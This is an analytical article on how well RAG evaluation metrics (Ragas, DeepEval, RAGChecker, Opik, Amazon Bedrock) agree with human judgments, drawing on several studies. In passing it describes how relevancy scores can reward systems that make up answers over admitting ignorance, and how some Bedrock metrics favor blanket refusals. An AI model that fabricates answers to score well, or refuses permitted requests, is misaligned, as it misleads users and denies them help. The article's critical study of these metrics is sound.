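An answer can be supported by the retrieved passages and still not address the question. If a customer asks how long she has to return her headphones, and the shop's assistant correctly tells her which warehouse handles returns, the reply can get a perfect score on either faithfulness metric. Ragas answer relevancy is the library's check for such replies. Es and colleagues call an answer relevant if it addresses the question directly and appropriately. Missing or redundant information should lower the score, but factual errors should not.

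The metric works backwards from the answer, as the documentation page Ragas' *Response Relevancy* explains:

1. The judge model reads the answer, without the question, and writes three questions that it might be answering.
2. An embedding model turns the real question and the three generated ones into embeddings. Here each embedding is one list of numbers for a whole sentence.
3. The score is the average cosine similarity between the real question and the generated ones.

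As a formula, with e for the embedding of the real question, gᵢ for the embedding of the i-th generated question and n for the number of generated questions:

AR = (1/n) Σ cos(gᵢ, e), where cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity treats each list as an arrow and measures how closely two arrows point in the same direction. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same. The score can be negative, though it usually falls between 0 and 1.

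In the documentation's example, the answer "The first superbowl was held on Jan 15, 1967" scores 0.917 for the question "When was the first super bowl?" If the answer said 1976 instead, a judge model would still write questions like "When was the first Super Bowl held?", so the score would hardly change. The metric is not meant to evaluate factual accuracy, according to the documentation.

*Answer Relevancy*, a page from the genetics project GeneNetwork, lists three questions generated from a real answer that named air pollution as the most cited environmental factor for the onset of asthma. None of the questions mentions air pollution, so an answer that named the wrong factor could have produced the same three. One question is also about the "leading cause" of asthma, which is not the same as the most cited factor.

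The procedure has a less obvious weakness with short answers. "January 15, 1967" fully answers the Super Bowl question, but the judge model is given only the date, which doesn't indicate that the question was about football. The generated questions should therefore be less similar to the real one than if the answer had repeated the question's words, and the score should be lower. Yes/no questions are the extreme case, because "No" could be the answer to almost any of them.

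### "I don't know" scores zero

The formula alone would give many refusals a high score, because they repeat enough of the question for it to be reconstructed. For example, *Evaluation of RAG Metrics for Question Answering in the Telecom Domain* (Roychowdhury, Soman and colleagues, 2024) quotes a system's reply that its text did not mention the bandwidth suitable for six paths in a certain channel model.

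Ragas now has a rule against this, although the metric's documentation page doesn't mention it. In the source code's prompt, as copied out by 청귤파파 (2024), in *[AI] RAGAS 공식 문서(docs) 파악하기*, the judge model has to write a question and flag whether the answer is noncommittal, meaning "evasive, vague, or ambiguous", with "I don't know" and "I'm not sure" as examples. NomaDamas' *Response Relevancy* documents a reimplementation that mirrors the core logic of Ragas. In that version, the score becomes 0 if the judge model flags the answer every time it generates a question.

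The rule makes no exception for questions that the documents can't answer. Suppose a team tests two systems on 100 questions, of which the documents cover 80, and every committed answer scores 0.9. The first system answers the 80 and says "I don't know" to the other 20, which score 0, so it averages 0.72. The second system makes up answers to those 20 and averages 0.90. A team that picks systems by this score would choose the one that guesses, and a team that tunes prompts by it would see deleting the instruction to admit ignorance as an improvement.

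Adding a faithfulness metric does not reliably fix this. Suppose the customer asks whether she can return the headphones to a shop abroad, and the documents contain nothing on the subject:

| Reply | Ragas answer relevancy | Ragas faithfulness | DeepEval faithfulness (default) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't have that information." | 0 | 0 or 1, depending on the judge model | 1 |
| "Yes, you can return them to any of our shops abroad." | about 0.9 | 0 | 1 |

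With DeepEval's default faithfulness, the invented reply scores at least as high as the refusal on both metrics. With Ragas faithfulness, the result depends on how the judge model treats the refusal. In Mohammadi's pilot, Ragas counted that same sentence as unsupported. When that happens, the refusal scores 0 on both metrics and the invented reply comes out ahead.

Partial refusals make the score unstable. If the judge model flags the answer "You have 30 days, but I'm not sure about postage" as noncommittal 80% of the time, independently for each of three generated questions, all three are flagged in 0.8³ = 51% of runs. The answer then scores 0 in those runs and perhaps 0.9 in the rest. With five questions, the chance of a zero drops to 33%. Ragas' *Metrics* calls the number of questions "strictness" and recommends 3 to 5, but a higher value makes the metric more lenient towards vague answers.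 The effect is probably smaller in practice, because real flags come from one model reading one text and so are not independent.

There is a reasonable case for scoring refusals as zero, provided they are also tracked separately. The monitoring company Langfuse, in *Answer relevance evaluation for LLM applications*, regards non-answers as the most common failure in question-answering systems. It recommends scoring a refusal as not relevant, even when refusing was right, and tracking refusals as a separate score. Similarly, Fox (2024) collected questions that she knew her sources could not answer and wrote a "dontknowness" metric, which measures how clearly a reply conveys that the system lacks the information. With the test questions split this way, a zero for refusing an answerable question is a fair penalty, and the unanswerable questions don't enter the relevancy average.

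### Fifty incomplete answers

The original evidence comes from the 50 questions of WikiEval. Es and colleagues had ChatGPT answer each question twice, once normally and once with the instruction to answer "in an incomplete manner". Two annotators chose the more relevant answer of each pair and agreed in about 90% of cases, compared with 95% for faithfulness. In 78% of pairs, Ragas gave the higher score to the answer the annotators preferred. When ChatGPT was asked to score each answer's relevance from 0 to 10, its scores matched the annotators' preference in 52% of pairs. When it was asked to pick the better answer, it matched them in 40%, which is below the 50% expected by chance.

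The 95% confidence interval around 0.78 runs from about 0.65 to 0.87. Ragas did better than chance, but it may have ranked up to a third of the pairs wrongly. Es and colleagues attribute the errors to the often subtle differences between the two answers. That is plausible, but people could tell most of the pairs apart, and missing information is one of the two faults the metric is supposed to penalize.

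WikiEval did not test the other fault, redundant information, nor did it test refusals or answers that are entirely off topic. The prompt in the paper has no question about noncommittal answers, so the 0.78 was measured on an earlier version of the metric, with gpt-3.5-turbo as the judge model and OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 for the similarities. The R study by Rehman and colleagues adds little, because its annotators gave nearly every answer full marks for relevance.

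### Same answers, different embeddings

Roychowdhury and colleagues at the telecom company Ericsson provide the clearest evidence that the score depends on the embedding model. In 2024, they tested a modified version of Ragas on 715 questions about telecom standards. The system retrieved one passage per question, and Mistral 7B, a small open model, wrote the answer. The researchers used two public embedding models and trained telecom versions of both. The table shows average scores for the questions where the system found the right passage.

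| Embedding model | Right passage found (of 715) | Answer relevancy | Faithfulness | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| llm-embedder | 493 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| llm-embedder, telecom version | 515 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| bge-large | 502 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| bge-large, telecom version | 526 | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.76 |

Given the right passage, the same model should write much the same answer whichever embedding model found the passage. Faithfulness and factual correctness barely change between embedding models, but answer relevancy ranges from 0.55 to 0.90. The telecom versions were better at finding passages but gave lower relevancy scores. A team that upgraded its embedding model and also used the new one for the metric could see its relevancy score fall by 0.2 while its system improved.

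This happens because cosine similarity has no common scale across embedding models. Some models place all texts in roughly the same direction, so even unrelated sentences get a high similarity, while others spread them widely. A threshold of 0.75 would pass the average answer with either public model and fail it with either telecom version. Among the answers in the table, the standard deviation of the scores was 0.04 with llm-embedder and 0.12 with the telecom version of bge-large, so a gain of 0.05 is more than one standard deviation with the first model but less than half of one with the second.

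Ragas lets the user choose the embedding model. An early version of Ragas' *Answer Relevance* shows how to use a bge model, and the current example uses OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. A published relevancy score is therefore hard to interpret unless the embedding model is named. A team can find the low end of its own score range by scoring each answer against a different question from the test set, as Krishnappa and colleagues did with mismatched answers for BERTScore.

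When the embedding model was held fixed, the score also barely depended on whether the system had found the right passage. With the untuned Mistral model, answers written from a wrong passage scored only 0.02 to 0.05 lower on relevancy, while factual correctness fell by at least 0.50. The metric does not measure accuracy, so this is not a fault, but it makes a good relevancy score very weak evidence that the system works.

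The metric's scores after fine-tuning are harder to defend. When Roychowdhury and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral to follow instructions, factual correctness with the telecom version of bge-large rose from 0.76 to 0.82, but answer relevancy fell from 0.55 to 0.36. Shorter answers would explain the drop, because they give the judge model fewer clues to the question. The answers are unlikely to have drifted off topic, since they became much more similar to the reference answers.

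The study's experts judged whether answers were correct and found wrong or trivial generated questions in the metric's intermediate outputs, but they did not rate relevance. The conclusion that answer relevancy is unreliable therefore rests on how the score behaves and on known problems with cosine similarity, without a direct comparison to human ratings of relevance. The modified version of Ragas also seems to have lacked the rule that scores noncommittal answers as zero. With llm-embedder, the 222 answers from wrong passages averaged 0.88 with a standard deviation of 0.04, and a single zero would have raised the standard deviation to about 0.07.

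### DeepEval's metric of the same name

DeepEval takes a more direct route. According to DeepEval's *Answer Relevancy*, the judge model splits the answer into statements and decides for each one whether it is relevant to the question. The score is

AR = R / S

where R is the number of relevant statements and S the number of all statements. There are no embeddings, so the problem of scale disappears, and the judge model sees the question, so a short answer loses nothing. But the formula can't register what an answer leaves out. The documentation for Ragas illustrates low relevance with the question of where France is and what its capital is, and an answer that gives only the location. DeepEval's formula gives that answer full marks. The table compares the two metrics on this question, assuming the judge model labels every statement correctly.

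| Answer | Ragas | DeepEval |
|---|---|---|
| France is in western Europe and Paris is its capital. | high | 2/2 = 1.0 |
| France is in western Europe and Lyon is its capital. | about as high | 2/2 = 1.0 |
| France is in western Europe. | lower | 1/1 = 1.0 |
| The first answer, plus two remarks about French cheese | depends on which questions the judge model writes | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| I don't know. | 0 | depends on the judge model |

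DeepEval has no stated rule for refusals. Its FAQ lists hedging among the causes of a low score and says that preambles and caveats lower the score even when the core answer is correct. A medical assistant could therefore lose points for advising a patient to see a doctor.

The optional "system_one" mode uses another formula, (2a + b + c) / 4. The Jev model judges whether every statement is relevant (a), whether the answer directly addresses the user's question (b), and how much of the answer is relevant (c). If Jev's judgments are correct and fully confident, the answer with the cheese remarks gets 0, 1 and 0.5, for a score of 0.375. The answer that omits the capital can still score 1.0, because none of the three judgments covers whether anything is missing.

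DeepEval's *Answer Relevancy* has also changed between versions. An early version described a cosine similarity computed by question-answering models, and a later one offered the Ragas metric as an alternative with a "similar" implementation. In Comet's *AnswerRelevance*, a language model judges how well the answer addresses the question within the given context, on a scale from 0 to 1. Mastra's *Answer relevancy scorer* includes an "unsure" verdict with a default weight of 0.3. Scores from these tools therefore can't be compared with each other.

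### What the name can fairly mean

In Ragas, answer relevancy measures how easily someone could guess the question from the answer, and it penalizes noncommittal answers. This overlaps enough with the ordinary meaning of relevance to flag off-topic answers, but the metric underrates terse answers and, judging by WikiEval, often misses incomplete ones. DeepEval's score is the share of an answer's statements that are on topic. "Topicality" would be a more accurate name, since an answer to half the question can score 1.0.

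Neither score supports conclusions about accuracy, and both libraries warn against drawing them. Some advice to users is less clear. *Ragas Evaluations*, from the monitoring company Datadog, presents faithfulness, answer relevancy and context precision scores together as a way to find answers with "a high likelihood" of being inaccurate. A low faithfulness score can help with that. But a developer who looks for the lowest relevancy scores will find evasive and rambling answers, not the Super Bowl answer with the wrong year, which scores about 0.917.

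## The Orange experiment: four libraries against two human raters

Most tests of faithfulness and answer relevancy examined one or two libraries on data built for the purpose. In *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts*, Brabant (2026), at the French telecom company Orange, compared metrics from four libraries on a RAG system that the company was developing for its own use. The libraries were Ragas, DeepEval, Comet's Opik, and RAGChecker, which Ru, Qiu and colleagues at Amazon and two Chinese universities introduced in a 2024 paper of the same name. The figures in the French original, *Évaluation de métriques de RAG dans un contexte applicatif*, cover 20 metrics for answers and 11 for retrieved passages.

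### Scoring the retrieved passages

Retrieval metrics score the passages a system retrieves, usually without using the model's answer. Suppose a customer asks how long she has to return her headphones and who pays the postage. The reference answer makes two claims: the limit is 30 days, and the customer pays. The system retrieves three passages of four statements each. The first is about warranties, the second has two statements about the 30-day limit, and the third lists opening hours. None mentions postage.

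Context precision, in Ragas and DeepEval, measures whether useful passages rank above useless ones. A judge model decides whether each passage helps to arrive at the reference answer. The score is

CP = (1/R) Σ vₖ × uₖ / k

where R is the number of useful passages, uₖ is the number of useful ones among the first k, and vₖ is 1 if passage k is useful and 0 otherwise. In the example, only the second passage is useful, so the score is 1/2. If that passage came first, the score would be 1. Useless passages at the end of the list cost nothing. In an example from Ragas' *Context Precision*, a passage on the Eiffel Tower followed by one on the Brandenburg Gate scores 1.0 for a question about the tower.

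Ragas also has a version, context utilization, that needs no reference answer because the judge model compares the passages with the system's own answer. If that answer is wrong, passages that support the mistake count as useful. DeepEval's *Contextual Precision* requires a reference answer for this reason.

Context recall is the share of claims in the reference answer that the passages support. DeepEval's *Contextual Recall* and RAGChecker's claim recall have the same formula. The judge model can inflate this score with its own knowledge. In an example from Ragas' *Context Recall*, the reference answer is that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and the only passage is "Paris is the capital of France." The score is 1.0, although the passage doesn't mention the tower. Judge models have less knowledge of a company's internal documents, so the problem should be smaller there.

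Context relevance is the share of statements in the passages that are relevant to the question, and it needs no reference answer. According to DeepEval's *Contextual Relevancy*, a low score is a reason to retrieve fewer and shorter passages. That advice can make a system worse. When Ru and colleagues increased the number of passages from 5 to 20, claim recall rose from 61.5% to 77.6%, and answer quality improved slightly.

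| Metric | Useful passage second | Useful passage first |
|---|---|---|
| Context precision (Ragas, DeepEval) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Context precision (RAGChecker) | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Context recall (Ragas, DeepEval), claim recall (RAGChecker) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Contextual relevancy (DeepEval) | 0.17 | 0.17 |

RAGChecker's context precision is the share of passages that are useful, whatever their order. Opik uses the same name for a different metric, which Comet's *Context Precision* describes as a score for the accuracy and relevance of the model's *answer*, given the context. Brabant therefore tested Opik's version as an answer metric.

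### Ninety-six questions about Orange's business

Orange's system answers French questions about the company's offers and customer relations. It retrieves passages by combining keyword and embedding search, and GPT-3.5 writes an answer from the top five. Employees wrote the 96 test questions from pages of the company's documents. For each question they also wrote a reference answer and marked the words in the document that contained it. The documents had no answer to 15 of the questions, so the correct reply was "I don't know".

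Two employees with expertise in language models scored every answer from 1 to 5:

- 5: factual and relevant, with the right amount of detail
- 4: factual, but lacking useful information or cluttered with unimportant details
- 3: partly correct, or "I don't know" when the documents had the answer
- 2: factually wrong
- 1: off topic

On this scale, a needless refusal beats a false answer, which is the opposite of how Ragas answer relevancy tends to rank them.

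The two raters' scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.85, with a 95% interval from about 0.78 to 0.90. Brabant treats 0.85 as an estimate of the highest correlation a metric could achieve. The real maximum is probably higher, because he compared the metrics with the average of the two raters' scores, which is more reliable than either rater's scores alone. If the raters' errors are independent, the reliability of the average is 2 × 0.85 / 1.85 = 0.92, and a perfect metric would correlate with it at √0.92 = 0.96.

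Orange's *Evaluation of RAG Metrics in an Application Context* links to a public repository with the scores and the analysis code, so other researchers can recompute the correlations. But they can't check whether a judge model's verdict on a particular answer was right, because the questions are confidential.

### What agreed with the raters

RAGChecker's answer metrics correlated very strongly with the human scores, and recall had the strongest correlation. Precision is the share of the answer's claims that the reference answer supports, recall is the share of the reference's claims that the answer contains, and F1 combines the two.

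METEOR, the overlap metric that accepts synonyms, also did surprisingly well, although some researchers consider it obsolete. Like other overlap metrics, it takes little compute, but its score would barely change if a "not" were missing.

Small differences between the metrics' scores mean little, because with 96 answers a correlation of 0.50 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.33 to 0.64. Brabant warns that the results depend heavily on his study design, and he did not set out to choose a winner.

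The four faithfulness and hallucination metrics, from Ragas, DeepEval and Opik, correlated only weakly with the human scores. Brabant expected this because these metrics don't use the reference answer. Results from Ru and colleagues suggest a more specific reason. In the best of the eight RAG systems they tested, the reference answer didn't support 38% of the claims in the answers, but the retrieved passages supported about 85% of those claims. Faithfulness metrics pass such claims even when they are outdated or irrelevant. Some of the claims may have been true details that the reference left out, but the Orange raters took off a point for unimportant details too.

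The system with the lowest faithfulness of the eight, at 87.9%, also had the second-highest F1. It used GPT-4, which added some correct facts from memory. The weak correlations at Orange are therefore evidence against using a faithfulness score as a substitute for overall quality. They are not evidence that faithfulness metrics fail to find unsupported claims, because nobody at Orange labelled those claims.

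### Two ways to count a found passage

To test the retrieval metrics against a standard that did not depend on a judge model, Brabant chose word-level recall, the share of the marked words that the five retrieved passages contain. Its correlation with the human scores was 0.35 (interval roughly 0.15 to 0.5). Document-level recall, a common alternative, counts a marked span as found if any retrieved passage comes from the same document. Its correlation was 0.05 (roughly −0.15 to 0.25). Orange's documents can be up to 14,025 words long, so a passage from the first page of one can get full credit for an answer near its end. The 0.35 is probably slightly too high, because Brabant chose word-level recall partly for its higher correlation.

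Finding the right words also doesn't guarantee a good answer. *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs* describes passages that are related to the question but don't help answer it. These passages can make a model's answer worse, and traditional retrieval metrics don't account for that harm.

Ragas's retrieval metrics that use no language model had a very weak correlation with word-level recall. They compare each retrieved passage with the marked span by Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. Suppose the system retrieves a 1,000-character passage that contains the whole 40-character marked span. Turning the passage into the span takes 960 deletions, so their similarity is only 1 − 960/1000 = 0.04, even though the system found the whole answer. Orange's spans ranged from 1 to 202 words. These metrics would work better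 if the reference passages were about as long as the retrieved ones.

DeepEval's contextual precision correlated above 0.5 with word-level recall, even though it doesn't use the marked spans. It needs a reference answer, but writing only that is less work than also marking every relevant span.

The strangest result was that RAGChecker's claim recall had a correlation of close to 0.7 with the human scores, twice that of word-level recall, even though it doesn't use the system's answer. Brabant doubts that retrieval quality alone can explain this. The gap may be partly because word-level recall is too strict. It counts only the words an employee marked, so if the system finds the same fact in a different document, word-level recall is 0 while claim recall gives full credit. But he suspects that claim recall also reflects something else, such as how easy the question is.

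### A metric that measures only difficulty

Easy questions tend to get good answers, so a metric that measures only how easy a question is will correlate with human scores even though it can't tell a good system from a bad one. The table shows two systems, A and B, answering the same four questions. People prefer A's answer every time. The "useful" metric also always scores A's answer higher, but the scores for both answers shift together from question to question for reasons unrelated to quality.

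| Question | People, A | People, B | Difficulty metric, A | Difficulty metric, B | Useful metric, A | Useful metric, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 5 | 4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 4 (hardest) | 2 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Average | 3.5 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Correlation with people | | | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

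In a study of system A alone, the difficulty metric would have a perfect correlation and the useful metric would have none. A team that relied on this study would choose the difficulty metric, which gives both systems 0.6. Pooling all eight answers from systems A and B does not solve the problem, since the correlations are then 0.91 for the difficulty metric and 0.29 for the useful one.

Researchers can remove the effect of question difficulty by comparing answers to the same question. Preference studies such as WikiEval do this by having people choose the better of two answers, so difficulty can't explain the original Ragas results. In the table, the useful metric agrees with people on all four pairs, while the difficulty metric ties on all four.

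With more systems, researchers can calculate the correlation across systems for each question and then average the results. Brabant cites work on machine translation by Perrella and colleagues (2024), which found that this greatly reduces the influence of such confounding factors. Correlating each system's average score with its average human rating also works in principle, because every system answers the same questions, but a study of eight systems then has only eight data points. Two other studies he cites found that the question-by-question method better separates good metrics from bad ones.

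All of these designs require more work than Orange's, because people have to rate answers from at least two systems. The result also depends on which systems the researchers pick, since a metric that can separate a strong system from a weak one may not separate two versions of the same system.

Brabant argues that his design can at least rule out metrics, because a metric that correlates poorly with the human scores does not measure the criterion. This holds for a team that wants to find a single system's worst answers. Opik's moderation score, for example, checks for harmful content and did not correlate with the human scores, so it would not help such a team. But the argument is too strong for comparisons between systems, as the useful metric in the table shows. Real metrics may behave similarly. Ragas answer relevancy is likely to give a bare "No" a low score whichever system wrote it,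 and 19 of Orange's 96 questions were yes/no questions. Such a metric could correlate poorly with human scores within one system but still give higher scores to a second system whose answers are more to the point.

### Two human studies from 2024

An Italian study, *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Question Answering with Large Language Models*, found a similar gap between metrics that use a reference answer and those that don't. Oro, Granata and colleagues had one RAG system answer 50 questions about books, 50 about film scripts and 50 in Italian about asset management. Three annotators scored the answers from 1 to 5 and settled disagreements by discussion. The table shows each metric's Spearman correlation with the annotators' scores. BEM is a small model trained to decide whether two answers are equivalent, and Ragas answer correctness compares the facts in an answer with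 those in the reference.

| Metric and judge model | Needs a reference | Books | Films | Asset management |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEM | yes | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Ragas answer correctness, GPT-4 Turbo | yes | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Ragas answer correctness, GPT-3.5 Turbo | yes | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| TruLens answer relevance, GPT-4 Turbo | no | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Ragas answer relevancy, GPT-4 Turbo | no | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.23 |

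The advantage of the reference-based metrics shrank on the asset-management questions, which had long, conversational answers that often drew on several paragraphs. These figures are rough because each set had only 50 questions. For example, a correlation of 0.41 has a confidence interval from about 0.15 to 0.6.

Because Oro and colleagues tested only one system, question difficulty could also explain part of their results. Difficulty may even favor metrics that use a reference answer, because a reference with many claims often belongs to a hard question. Such a metric can track difficulty without measuring answer quality well.

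The human study by Ru and colleagues avoids this problem. They combined two retrievers with four language models to make eight systems, and drew 280 pairs of answers, each pair from two systems answering the same question. Two annotators compared the answers in each pair on a five-step scale, from significantly worse to significantly better. For each metric, the researchers then calculated the correlation between the difference in its two scores and the annotators' preference. Llama 3 70B was the judge model wherever a metric needed one. These are some of the Pearson correlations:

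| Metric | Correctness | Completeness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGChecker | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Ragas answer similarity | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| TruLens answer relevance | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Ragas answer relevancy | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Ragas faithfulness | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Second annotator | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

The top three metrics all use the reference answer, so the advantage of reference-based metrics in the other studies probably wasn't only due to difficulty. Ragas faithfulness had no detectable association with the human ratings. There was little variation for it to detect, since RAGChecker's own faithfulness metric put all eight systems between 88% and 96%.

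RAGChecker's lead over the other reference-based metrics is less certain than the paper suggests. Ragas answer similarity, the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the answer and the reference, had a higher Spearman correlation than RAGChecker on completeness (0.61 against 0.58). The comparison was also uneven, because RAGChecker could use a different metric for each column, while every other row is a single metric. The annotators also saw, next to each answer, a critique in which GPT-4 compared it with the reference, which may have pushed their preferences towards the metrics that make the same comparison.

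RAGChecker also needs a lot of computing, because it checks claims from the answer and the reference against several texts. *CCRS* (2025) presents a simpler set of judge-model metrics that need less computing and separated systems about as well as RAGChecker, or better, on recall and faithfulness. But a metric can separate systems consistently and still rank them in the wrong order, so its scores would also have to agree with human ratings.

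Ru and colleagues did not compare their retrieval metrics with human judgments, but their results help show whether claim recall measures retrieval or only question difficulty. When they replaced keyword search with a stronger retriever, claim recall rose from 74.0% to 83.5% on the same questions, and F1 rose by 2.4 to 3.9 points with each of the four language models. Claim recall therefore does measure retrieval, since a metric that measured only difficulty would not have changed. However, claim recall and F1 relied on the same judge model and reference answers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than human ratings would be.

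With the retriever fixed, however, claim recall behaves like the difficulty metric in the table. All four systems with the stronger retriever had a claim recall of 83.5%, while their F1 ranged from 45.0% to 52.7%. If Orange replaced GPT-3.5 with a better model and kept its retriever, claim recall would not change, even though it correlates at nearly 0.7 with the human scores.

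## Amazon Bedrock's built-in scores and other judgments of harm

Amazon Bedrock is a service from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, that gives companies access to models from many developers. It also sells evaluation by judge models. This feature became generally available on 20 March 2025, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Model Evaluation LLM-as-a-judge is now generally available* (2025). A user uploads a file of prompts and chooses one of the more than 20 judge models listed in AWS's *Evaluate model performance using another LLM as a judge*. The user then picks from the eleven metrics defined in AWS's *Use metrics to understand model performance*: correctness, completeness, faithfulness, helpfulness, logical coherence, relevance, following instructions, professional style and tone, harmfulness, stereotyping and refusal.

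Bedrock's judge model reads the prompt and the whole response, writes a short explanation and picks a label, which Bedrock converts to a number between 0 and 1. Ragas and DeepEval instead split the response into claims. AWS's *LLM-as-a-judge on Amazon Bedrock Model Evaluation* advertises "human-like evaluation quality" at up to 98% lower cost.

### What the judge model is asked

AWS publishes its judge prompts, so anyone can compare each prompt with its metric's name. The wording varies somewhat between judge models. The table summarizes five of the prompts in AWS's *Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4.0*.

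| Metric | What the judge model decides | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | How much of the response is faithful to the task and its context | 5 steps |
| Correctness | Whether the response is correct | 3 steps |
| Logical coherence | Whether the arguments follow from one another | 5 steps |
| Harmfulness | Whether the response contains harmful content, such as insults, hate, violence, sexual content or stereotypes | yes/no |
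| Stereotyping | Whether the response contains biased or stereotypical content about a group | yes/no |

AWS defines faithfulness in two ways. In its overview, it describes the metric as checking for information that is not in the prompt. The judge prompt penalizes such information only if it contradicts the context or if the task requires an answer based on the context, as summarization does. In the headphones example, the remark about free postage should lower the score only if the developer's prompt restricts the model to the retrieved passage. Bedrock's faithfulness metric therefore works like Ragas's rule on some prompts and like DeepEval's default on others.

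The correctness prompt for developers without reference answers seems to contain an editing mistake. It describes a correct response as one with the same meaning as the reference response, but includes only the question and the response to be scored. AWS's *Anthropicv2Claude 3.5 Sonnet* has the same text for an older judge model. The judge model must rely on its own knowledge, so its score may not reflect correctness on subjects it knows little about.

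Several metrics favor refusals. Suppose a system answers every request with "I can't help with that." Under the Claude Sonnet 4 prompts, an evasive response is faithful by default and counts as following instructions. It should also get the top coherence score, because the judge model gives the top label when a response needs no reasoning, and it contains no harm or stereotypes. Only metrics such as helpfulness would penalize this system. The refusal metric would show how often it refuses, but not whether it should have, because the judge model decides only whether the response is a refusal. Ragas answer relevancy makes the opposite error and scores even a justified refusal as zero.

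Under the harmfulness prompt, a response also counts as harmful if it summarizes harmful content from the input. That may be right for a children's app, but a tool that summarizes abusive messages for moderators would be scored as harmful even when it works as intended.

### Han and colleagues' 712 interview excerpts

*How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) compared Bedrock's scores with human ratings on a task that has no single right answer. For each of 712 excerpts from interviews with eight mathematics teachers, five models explained in one sentence what the speaker was trying to express. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored all 3,560 responses on the five metrics in the table above. Trained evaluators rated 60 responses from 1 to 5 for accuracy, preservation of nuance, and coherence, with three people rating each response.

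The table shows the Spearman correlations between Bedrock's scores and the human ratings.

| Bedrock metric | Human accuracy | Human nuance | Human coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Correctness | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| Harmfulness | −0.68 | −0.53 | 0.26 |
| Stereotyping | −0.55 | −0.87 | −0.67 |

Bedrock's coherence score tracked human ratings of accuracy and nuance best, while its faithfulness and correctness scores tracked human ratings of coherence. Every correlation in the table is based on only five points, the average scores of the five models, so these results are only weak evidence that each metric measures something other than the quality it is named for.

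Five models can be ranked in 120 ways, and 10 of those rankings would give a correlation of at least 0.9 in one direction or the other. A random order would therefore produce a correlation that strong 8% of the time. The paper reports p = 0.04 for the two correlations of 0.90, which matches a standard approximation that is inaccurate for so few points. With 15 correlations in the table, chance could easily produce one that high.

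The human averages are also rough, because each model had only 12 rated responses. These came from different excerpts for each model, so a model with harder excerpts would look worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro often stopped in the middle of a sentence, and it came last in the human ratings of coherence and on Bedrock's faithfulness, correctness and coherence. Part of the agreement may therefore only show that people and the judge model both gave lower scores to unfinished responses.

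Bedrock's coherence score barely distinguished good responses from bad ones. It gave full marks to 59 of the 60 rated responses, probably because a one-sentence interpretation contains little reasoning to check. Command R+ ranked third of the five models on this metric with an average of 4.997 out of 5, which could result from just two one-point deductions across 712 responses. The correlations of 0.63 and 0.67 depend on differences this small.

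The individual responses are more informative about faithfulness. When an interviewer exclaimed "oh my god, that's a lot", one model wrote that the interviewer was astonished. Human evaluators gave this response an average of 4.89, but its faithfulness score was 2.00 on the same scale because the judge model marked it down for information that was "not explicitly stated". Another model turned "Mmm, for math teacher. Yeah, okay" into a description of extensive experience as an educator. Human evaluators gave this 2.22, while Bedrock gave it full marks for faithfulness. Han and colleagues chose these cases for their large disagreements, so the examples don't show how common such errors are. A correlation across all 60 rated responses would have been a better test than one across five averages.

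The paper recommends using Bedrock to eliminate weak models before people compare the rest. Human judgments and Bedrock's scores put the same two models at the bottom overall, but differed on which came last. Two random rankings of five models would share the same bottom two one time in ten, so this match is weak support for the recommendation.

### Four flagged responses

Han and colleagues also conclude that harmfulness and stereotyping scores give little information about interpretive quality and that researchers can leave them out. This is sensible advice for people analyzing interviews, but it is not evidence against the harm metric, because a harm score is not supposed to track how well a response interprets a teacher's words. A correlation near zero would be discriminant evidence in the metric's favor, but only weak evidence, because a broken metric that gave random scores would produce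 the same result.

The actual correlations, between −0.68 and 0.26, are based on very few flags, because conversations about mathematics lessons contain hardly any harm. Converted back into counts, the published averages mean that the judge model flagged four of the 3,560 responses as harmful: two from Command R+ and one each from Llama 4 Scout and Qwen 3. Without the two flags for Command R+, the correlation with human accuracy would change from −0.68 to −0.15.

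A proper test of the judge model needs both harmful and harmless responses, labelled by people who have not seen the model's verdicts. The important results are the share of harmful responses that the model misses and the share of harmless ones that it flags.

### Similar agreement, opposite errors

Three studies compared their own harm judges with human labels in this way. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o mini as its judge, and *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) used a Gemini model. *SARSteer* (2025) tested a judge on responses from models that accept audio.

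| Study | Responses | Raw agreement | Harmful responses missed | Harmless responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* | 200 | 93% | 13 of 112 (12%) | 1 of 88 (1%) |
| *SARSteer* | 500 | 91% | 3 of 186 (2%) | 43 of 314 (14%) |
| *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* | 1,050 | 95% | 23 of 161 (14%) | 25 of 889 (3%) |

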